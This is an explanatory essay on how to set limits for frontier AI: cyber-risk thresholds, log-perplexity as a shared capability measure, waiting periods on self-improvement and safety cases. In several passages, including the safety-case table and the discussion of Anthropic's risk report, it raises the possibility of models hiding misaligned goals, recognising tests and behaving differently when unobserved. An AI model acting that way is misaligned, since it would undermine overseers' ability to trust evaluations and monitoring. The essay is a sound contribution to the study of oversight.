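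The ten types add up to $67.9 billion a year. The calculation counts only extra attempts, so we don't need to subtract the $500 billion at the end. However, the calculation omits the harm from existing attackers who start using the model. If the success rate of the original 50,000 ransomware attempts also rose from the assumed 50 per cent to 60 per cent, another 5,000 attacks would succeed and add $20 billion.

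Anterola and colleagues compare the total with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 per cent, of its level under public access. The developer could still give more than 1.5 per cent of users access by admitting many honest customers and keeping out nearly all the attackers.

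Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, so these numbers are not a forecast. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion. They took the 60 per cent success rate from a simulated attack on a company network, which the model completed in six out of ten attempts. When they multiplied the chances of success at each stage of a similar attack, they got 8.4 per cent. They acknowledge this sevenfold difference but don't resolve it. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If better defences prevented 75 per cent of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

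A more basic problem with the $1 billion comparison is that California's figure is for damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is an annual total. Almost three-quarters of that total comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and fraud, in which no single event would come close to $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use California's figure only as an order-of-magnitude reference. Even so, $1 billion is a very strict limit for an annual total. It is only 0.2 per cent of the cybercrime baseline, so any popular tool that made cybercrime slightly easier could exceed it. The calculation is better evidence that a public release could cause a lot of ordinary crime than that it could cause a catastrophe.

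### Why the form of release matters

The table below shows that the same calculation gives very different results for different kinds of release, even for one model with one set of capabilities. The range covers baselines from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
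| Anyone, through the company's service | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

Under a limit of $1 billion, the developer could give the model to vetted users but could not release it to the public. A capability test can't distinguish these cases, because the model would get the same score in both. A developer can therefore use a capability threshold to determine that it needs safeguards, but not whether a particular release with particular safeguards is safe enough. A risk threshold would give a definite meaning to promises like OpenAI's to "sufficiently minimize" risk. In this example, safeguards would be sufficient if they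 prevented about 98.5 per cent of the harm that public access would add.

The exposure figures also depend on who the attackers are. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting reduces the harm from the least skilled attackers to 0.1 per cent of its level under public access, but the harm from state-level attackers only to 9 per cent, because state-level attackers can pose as legitimate customers. Downloadable weights get a higher figure than public access because users can copy the model, train it further and remove its safeguards.

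These are also guesses, and the result for vetted users is sensitive to them. If vetting and monitoring let through a little more than three times as much harm as Anterola and colleagues assume, the total would exceed $1 billion. They therefore treat the required reduction as a target for auditors, who would need to measure how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often jailbreaks work and how easily someone could steal an account or the weights. The conclusion about public access is much more robust, because the added harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of baselines.

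Downloadable models also warrant different treatment because a company can't effectively recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley. They suggest setting thresholds for these models well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it. They also argue that a developer shouldn't justify a new open release by comparing it with its last one, since the accepted risk could then creep up with each release.

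Anterola and colleagues don't use their calculation to set a cyber threshold. The lowest threshold they propose is based on capability. A developer must add safeguards once its model can complete the whole simulated network attack, even occasionally, with a fixed computing budget. They say this threshold would stand even if someone revised all the dollar figures. Their work therefore supports the claim that release conditions matter, but it doesn't follow Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to choose an acceptable risk and work out the capability threshold from it.

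### Biology and AI research

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support any number. Estimates of how often cyberattacks succeed can be checked because cyberattacks happen all the time, whereas sophisticated biological attacks almost never happen. Experts can estimate how many people would attempt one with AI, how often they would succeed and how many people would die, but there is no record of attacks to check those estimates against.

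The structure of the calculation is still useful. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the pathogen, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. Because an attacker must complete every stage, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. Language models help most with planning and the parts of enhancement that depend on information. If the physical stages remain very difficult, the overall chance stays low even when a model makes planning easy.

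This is less reassuring when the possible harm is very large. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of planning the attack correctly and a 1 per cent chance of completing everything else. The overall chance is 0.5 per cent, and a model that guarantees a correct plan raises it to 1 per cent. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the expected deaths from each attempt rise from 5,000 to 10,000. The physical barriers keep the attack unlikely, but help with planning still doubles the expected harm.

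The product can also be too low if attackers have several ways to complete a stage. For instance, someone might acquire a pathogen by collecting it from the environment or by ordering synthetic DNA. If each of two independent routes has a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 per cent. Anterola and colleagues can't say how many routes attackers have, and they warn that automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design are weakening the physical barriers.

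For a biology threshold, experts would have to estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, especially the physical ones, and give a range for each estimate. A simulation would then combine these ranges. The model might cross the threshold if its help doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. So far, nobody has produced the estimates for the physical stages.

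For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the speed of progress rather than a calculation of expected harm, because such research has no precedent and could make many different dangers worse. A model would cross the limit if it caused AI to improve at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 in the earlier trend. This was about 2.7 times as fast, so Mythos Preview did not cross the limit.

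### Can a threshold work with such poor estimates?

The most obvious objection to risk thresholds is that the estimates are too uncertain to use. In the cyber calculation, the baseline alone varies by a factor of ten.

One answer is to give a range and decide in advance which part of it must be below the threshold. Raman and colleagues describe two rules for studies of how much a model helps attackers. Under the first, the model passes if the average estimate is below the threshold. Under the second, it passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is an increase of 0.5 percentage points in the chance of an attack, and the estimate is 0.3 with a range from 0.1 to 0.9. The model passes under the first rule and fails under the second. Raman and colleagues say that when the range includes the threshold, evaluators should do more work with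 a larger sample. The stricter rule gives developers a reason to collect better evidence, because a narrower range could allow them to release the model.

This works only if more evidence can narrow the range. A larger trial can measure how well novices write plans, but not how many people would attempt a biological attack. If the range stays wide, its upper end might always be above the threshold, and the decision would depend almost entirely on the rule for handling uncertainty. Someone could still defend a cautious rule on the grounds that a mistaken delay is easier to reverse than a pandemic, but the numerical estimate would add little to that argument.

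Developers also have an incentive to underestimate risk. Fixing the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to argue later that a high risk is acceptable, but the company can argue that the risk is low instead. Koessler and colleagues concede that uncertain estimates make this easy and give the result "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. Regulators would be able to contribute because governments know more than companies about potential attackers, though companies know more about what their models can do.

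Another suggestion is to have different people estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but it wouldn't correct a bias that all the assessors share. If five assessors each estimate their stage 20 per cent too low, the product is about a third of what it should be (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The assessors therefore need to be independent of the company as well as of each other.

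Even honest assessors might leave out the dangers they can't quantify. Raman and colleagues recommend probabilistic risk assessment, which adapts the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries. But they warn that relying on it alone could focus attention on dangers whose probability can be meaningfully estimated, so they want developers to use qualitative assessments too. Their list of intolerable risks includes large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which would be hard to express as a yearly number of deaths.

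Their specific proposals show how difficult it is to turn a principle into a number. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they recommend treating the risk as intolerable if a model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals, which is a capability threshold. For misinformation, they give an example with numerical limits on reach and engagement, but leave the numbers as *x* and *y*. They explain that giving novices access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if the novices' chance of success were close to zero, but without reliable estimates they prefer to set the threshold conservatively. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety before the harm becomes severe.

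Better methods may eventually make risk thresholds more practical. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and compared two approaches. One estimates the likelihood and severity of specific scenarios, much as Anterola and colleagues do. The other uses Bayesian networks, which represent how the chance of each event depends on others and let evaluators update the estimates when new evidence arrives. A Bayesian network could reflect that an attacker who succeeds at one difficult stage is probably skilled enough to succeed at the next. But experts would still have to supply many of the probabilities, which they find hard to calibrate well. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best method, even though the EU's code of practice requires developers to use the "state of the art".

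Koessler and colleagues think people should start discussing acceptable levels of risk before the methods are ready. Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down. Writing it down would expose disagreements that capability thresholds hide, including one over how to weigh benefits against risks. Koessler and colleagues would always consider benefits when setting a risk threshold, so a more beneficial technology could have a higher one. Raman and colleagues think no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and would weigh benefits only against risks below that level.

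## The case for a common limit on general capability

Capability thresholds and risk thresholds only work for dangers that somebody has anticipated. A company with thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and AI research will test for those, but its next model could have another dangerous ability that nobody is looking for. Supporters of a common limit would instead restrict how capable a model is overall. All the leading developers would stop at the same level until they could oversee a more capable model.

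The idea goes back at least to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed an international authority that could inspect and restrict any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute. OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this practical.

### Why compute is a poor measure of general capability

Compute thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁶ in the revoked US order, don't require anyone to list the dangers. By a common rule of thumb, a developer can estimate the operations needed for training as roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the EU's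 threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

But efficiency gains can quickly make a fixed threshold too lax. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Soon after that, a developer could train an equally capable model without reaching the EU's threshold. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would need to know how fast efficiency was improving, which companies don't usually publish.

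Compute is also a poor guide to the capability a model gains after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to improve it at tasks such as science problems and coding. A regulator could add the operations used in this stage to the total, but each may add much more or much less capability than an operation used in pretraining. And when a model reasons at length before answering, it uses compute that isn't part of training.

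### What log-perplexity measures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare how well their pretrained models predict text. OpenAI has used this measure internally for years.

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. If a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, and their average is 1.21. Perplexity is e^1.21, or 3.36, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice between 3.36 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

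Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, because good predictions reduce the space needed to store a text. An ideal code uses one bit for a token with a probability of 0.5, two bits for 0.25 and three bits for 0.125. The four tokens above take 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits. A better model would give the right tokens higher probabilities and need fewer bits.

To predict a text well, a model has to learn a lot of what its author knew. It can't reliably predict the last line of a mathematical proof without following some of the mathematics. Lower log-perplexity on ordinary text could therefore indicate greater ability in many fields at once, including fields nobody has thought to test.

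### Pachocki's figures and proposal

Pachocki measures OpenAI's models on held-out samples of the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, working through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model at about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today".

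Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set, with OpenAI's permission. In a roundup of reactions to the proposal in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman as saying this puts the model in the same range as the pretrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table below converts these figures into perplexity and the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, which is 1 divided by the perplexity.

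| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model when open mathematics problems began to fall | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The models differ much less in how well they predict than in what they can do. A model that predicts seven percentage points better than GPT-4 solves problems that professional mathematicians had left open.

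Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other metrics, and promise not to cross it until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He wants a concrete milestone for this, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on a second limit and a second milestone, and so on. He doesn't give a number for the first limit.

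Log-perplexity has some practical advantages over the capability tests in safety frameworks. A developer can measure it throughout pretraining, so it could see a model approaching the limit and stop the run. Testers also don't need elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, because they only read off the probabilities the model assigns to an existing text. This may become more important, since Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them. The measure also doesn't become obsolete as quickly as most benchmarks. Testing GPT-2 on a modern set of hard problems would reveal very little, and the benchmarks of its time were mostly too easy by the time of GPT-4.

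### Does the unpredictability help or hurt the case?

Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, agrees, writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where those abilities would fall on the axis of OpenAI's graph.

This is a good reason not to rely only on a list of known dangers, but it also makes the common limit hard to set. If nobody knows what a model at 0.70 will be able to do, nobody can show that 0.70 is too high or that 0.74 is safe.

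Supporters can answer that the limit depends on what people can oversee, so they don't have to predict each ability. If developers can reliably detect when a model is planning something harmful, an unexpected ability is less dangerous, because they have a good chance of noticing if the model misuses it. If they can't, they have a reason to stop at their current level of capability. On this view the exact number matters less than the milestone, and developers could reasonably set the first limit a little beyond their present models. The answer is weaker for misuse by outsiders, since an attacker who steals a model's weights can run it without monitoring.

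It's also unclear how much of the models' improvement comes from better prediction. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but points out that many things were improving at once. Log-perplexity would fall as mathematical ability rose even if something else, such as better reinforcement learning, caused most of the gain. OpenAI could test this by giving the same later training to several pretrained models of different quality. If the mathematical breakthroughs appeared only at a log-perplexity below about 0.76, OpenAI's case would be much stronger.

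A general limit would also hold back useful abilities. If a model crosses a biology threshold, its developer can restrict who gets help with pathogens and still offer the model for other work. A developer that stops pretraining at 0.72 gives up whatever a better model would have done for medicine. This loss is easier to justify if the limit is temporary and developers are working seriously on the milestone.

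### Can companies compare their figures?

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared metric. The first is that it is hard to compare across companies, which train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. Code is often repetitive, so a model might have a log-perplexity of 0.8 on code and a much higher one on novels. A company that trained mostly on novels could have an excellent model that does badly on OpenAI's codebase. Similarly, Pachocki says that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general capabilities because of what OpenAI trained them on.

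Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a second company's software treats the four-token text above as two tokens, and its model needs the same 7 bits to store it. The second company divides by two tokens instead of four, so its log-perplexity is 2.43 instead of 1.21, even though the two models predict the text equally well.

Suleyman suggests bits per byte as a solution. If the text takes up 16 bytes, both models score 7 bits ÷ 16 bytes = 0.44, whatever tokens they use. But companies would still need a common text. Microsoft could compare itself directly with OpenAI only because it uses the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test set, which Suleyman calls a special case. An independent body could solve this by keeping a secret test set and running every company's pretrained models on it.

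Tokens might even distort the comparison between OpenAI's own models. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If its larger vocabulary makes tokens longer on average, they will be harder to predict and an equally good model will appear worse. Some readers of the graph worry that the figures don't correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the held-out test set is small.

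Even without a common test, outsiders can see how quickly each company is improving by its own measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. It falls over time, as OpenAI's does, but equal figures on the two curves don't necessarily mean equally capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss (his term for the same measure) an excellent research tool, but he thinks a complete system for pacing AI development would have to make up for loss's drawbacks as a limit.

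### Abilities that don't lower log-perplexity

The second weakness Pachocki identifies is that predicting the next token isn't a task anyone cares about in itself. This matters because the measure can fail to track useful abilities closely, as it did at OpenAI for almost three years. According to Mowshowitz, the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The figures began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

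Pachocki acknowledges the cause in the third weakness he lists, which is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's log-perplexity, OpenAI could probably still have built GPT-5.2, and the limit would have done little to slow the biggest improvements of those years.

Pachocki would probably reply that later training only brings out abilities already latent in the pretrained model. GPT-4 could make some use of chain-of-thought reasoning before anyone trained a model specifically for it. If so, log-perplexity might measure a model's potential, which is sensible to limit. But if developers can spend three years finding new abilities in models of about the same quality, a limit that is safe when they agree on it may not stay safe. Developers would have to lower the permitted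 capability of pretrained models as later training improved.

A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to spend more on other ways of improving their models. A company that had reached the limit could put its next billion dollars into reinforcement learning and stay within the rules. A common limit may therefore have to rely largely on the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal. These would probably include tests of the finished model, which brings back the problem of deciding what to test for.

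### The unknown floor

The fourth weakness Pachocki lists is that nobody knows the lowest possible log-perplexity for OpenAI's test set. It is above 0 because no model, however good, can predict all text with certainty. An author could have chosen another word, or a programmer another variable name.

The lowest possible error affects how much improvement a given reduction represents. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.76 to 0.68. If the lowest possible error is 0.60, the avoidable error has halved, from 0.16 to 0.08. If it is 0.30, the avoidable error has fallen by about a sixth, from 0.46 to 0.38. Pachocki expects smaller gains to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor. Developers should therefore place later limits closer together, but they can't calculate how much closer.

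The companies' different positions also make agreement harder. If they set the first limit at 0.76, OpenAI would have to stop immediately, while Microsoft, at 0.819, could keep improving until it reached 0.76. A limit below 0.76 would let the leader continue for a while, but it might permit the abilities that worry Pachocki. A leading company might still accept the stricter limit if it expected rivals to stop there too, since it would lose some of its lead without falling behind.

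### Who should set the limit?

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, gave it a broader purpose in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman argued that systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control, so society has to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

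Altman and Brockman think a system whose actions people can't follow would be a problem even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that its goals matched human values. People would have no good way to notice its mistakes or overrule it. This is a further reason for a general limit, and unlike the argument from hidden abilities, it would still apply if testing became very good.

Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, and the criteria for the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. But no point on the log-perplexity scale represents human intelligence, so the other evaluations would have to measure how far ahead of people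 a model was.

The plan relies on developers agreeing to it. Altman and Brockman note that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and a common limit would help reduce that uncertainty. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the two don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the test set is its private code. A company that suspected a rival of cheating would have little reason to keep its own promise.

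A few hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the last principle would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model above certain capability thresholds if it lacked matching safeguards.

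Amodei welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure of capability. Before the essay appeared, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability evaluations but hadn't named a concrete alternative. A regulator with the power to block models would need a concrete measure, because a company would probably challenge any decision it couldn't have predicted from the rules.

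A law would address the suspicion that rivals are cheating, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever enforces it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan, and he expects established companies to write the rules in their own favour. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and audits, but in a later issue of thezvi he doubts that they would restrain a company determined to get around them.

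Others think that slowing down isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause because he values AI's benefits, fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and believes that companies can build AI safely. A ban would still need a test for when AI is too powerful to control, so its supporters would face the same measurement problem as Pachocki. They would have less reason to worry about setting the limit too low, since they would rather lose some benefits than risk losing control.

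### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. He wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait before developers use a much more capable new model to develop its successor. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. People would have time to study the new model while developers continued research with older ones.

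The wait limits how often the loop can repeat. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it can help with the next, at most four such steps fit in a year, even if development itself takes no time. A 60-day wait allows six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted allows 26. Training a frontier model takes much longer than 14 days, so Anthropic's rule wouldn't slow the loop much unless development became extremely fast. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

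A waiting period is simpler than a threshold for each danger, since a company can count days without knowing what its model can do. But it doesn't limit how much more capable each model is than the last, and four very large steps in a year could be more dangerous than twenty small ones. A waiting period also needs a definition of a "much more capable" model, or companies could release a series of slightly better models that never have to wait. A common measure such as log-perplexity would help, though it would miss improvements from later training.

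Enforcement would be difficult because the rule concerns what a company does with a model in private. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment work from its 14-day wait and decides for itself what belongs in those categories. It isn't always clear which work qualifies. A tool that finds errors in training code, for example, might make the next model both safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators could observe how staff use the new model during the wait, but they would still need a rule for cases like this.

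### Limits on the rate of progress

A developer or regulator could also limit the speed of improvement directly. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

A common limit on general capability seems reasonable if the main danger is that safety work falls behind. Suppose developers need a year to learn how to monitor each new generation of models. If a new generation also takes a year, they can keep up. If progress doubles in speed, they will be one generation behind after a year and two behind after two years, even if no model crosses a threshold for biology or cyberattacks.

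Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research already includes a doubling in the pace of progress, and Anterola and colleagues proposed a fivefold increase that lasts three months. The increase has to last because developers release models at irregular intervals, and one unusually good release can make progress look fast for a few weeks. But the three-month requirement also delays the warning. At five times the normal speed, a developer will have made 15 months of ordinary progress before it crosses the limit.

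Both thresholds are supposed to detect progress caused by AI, but AI's contribution is hard to measure. Suppose a company's scores on some index normally rise by 16 points a year, and this year they rise by 32. If the company has also opened a large new data centre, its scores might have risen by 24 points without help from AI. In that case AI has made progress 32 ÷ 24 = 1.33 times as fast, although the total speed has doubled. But perhaps researchers were running out of easy ideas and would have managed only 8 points by themselves, in which case AI has made progress four times as fast. The company can observe the 32-point rise but has to estimate how much scores would have risen without AI.

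In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. This is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's models also improved much faster in 2026, and their log-perplexity fell steeply. But Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

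Measuring how much faster researchers complete their own tasks isn't enough to show how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes four weeks of programming and six weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If AI halves the programming time, the project takes eight weeks instead of ten, so it is only 1.25 times as fast. Even if AI did all the programming instantly, the project would still take six weeks. But AI could speed up the project much more if it came up with better experiments, which is the kind of change Pachocki expects. He thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances like the one in mathematics could come in pretraining as soon as 2027.

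A company could get better evidence by giving some research teams its newest model, giving similar teams an older one and comparing their results over several months. This would be expensive, and staff might share ideas between the teams. With a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the company could make a rougher comparison by checking whether research sped up when the wait ended.

The result also depends on the measure of progress. Measured by log-perplexity, OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost any normal improvement afterwards would count as an enormous acceleration. As log-perplexity approached its unknown floor, progress would appear to slow down even if the models' abilities were growing faster than before.

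## The case for overall judgement in place of fixed lines

Limits on capability, risk and the pace of progress all depend on measurements that developers can't yet make well. Some people conclude that no fixed line should decide whether a model is safe. They think a developer should gather all its evidence about the model, the safeguards and the users, and use it to argue that this system is safe enough for a particular use.

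One reason to prefer overall judgement to fixed lines is that a model's danger depends on how several factors combine, as Anterola and colleagues found when they compared different ways of releasing the same model.

A fixed line also commits the developer to evidence it chose before it knew the model. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

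### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim about what is safe, for which use and for how long. The developer backs the claim with evidence, such as test results and security records, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. The developer also states the assumptions that the argument relies on but hasn't shown to be true. Critics can then challenge a specific step.

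Suppose a model has crossed a cyber threshold because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Its developer wants to let 50 security companies use it for six months to look for flaws in their clients' software. The developer claims that this access won't significantly increase the chance of a severe cyberattack. It argues that there are four ways the access could do so, and that each is unlikely.

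| Part of the claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers won't get accounts | Investigators posing as customers tried to pass the identity checks 300 times and always failed | Real attackers are no better at this than the investigators |
| Customers won't attack other people's systems | Software blocks every target that a client hasn't approved, and testers couldn't get round it | Clients own the systems they approve |
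| Nobody will steal the weights | An outside team tried for two months and failed | No state will make a much greater effort |
| The model won't attack anything on its own initiative | It stayed within its approved targets in 10,000 supervised tasks | It behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested |

The argument also assumes that there isn't a fifth way.

The investigators' 300 failed attempts to get an account are good evidence against a success rate above 1 per cent, but not against a rate of 0.5 per cent. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, all 300 would fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a rate of 0.5 per cent, attackers who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one account. The developer could run more tests, or it could argue that its monitoring would catch attackers before they did much damage with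 one account, since a strong safeguard can make up for a weaker one in a safety case.

The conclusion applies only to these 50 companies and these six months. The developer would need a new argument to admit 5,000 companies or connect the model to new tools.

### A published example

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. The part on misalignment, in which a model has goals or tendencies its developer didn't intend, makes eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than it believes, or their capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

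One of the eight claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

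Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the chance of a hidden problem starts at 1 in 5, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each argument halves the odds. After four arguments the odds are 1 to 64, a chance of about 1.5 per cent. But if the same mistake undermines all four, they might be worth no more than one, and the chance would be about 11 per cent. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether a model good at hiding its goals could have produced all the evidence.

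Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. A review by Claude may well find errors, but it isn't independent evidence about whether people can trust Claude.

Outside reviewers can also accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

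### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended this unconditional pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

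The policy still has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research, and it has one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. It has none for cyberattacks. When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" about safety, which usually means showing that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

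Anthropic must now also publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. The report must describe the threats, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The company must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it says "are not hard commitments".

Some of these goals are concrete. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal method by January 2027 that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. It reported meeting this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the method with reward programmes it ran between April and September. Outsiders could see the target and the date, but Anthropic assessed the result itself.

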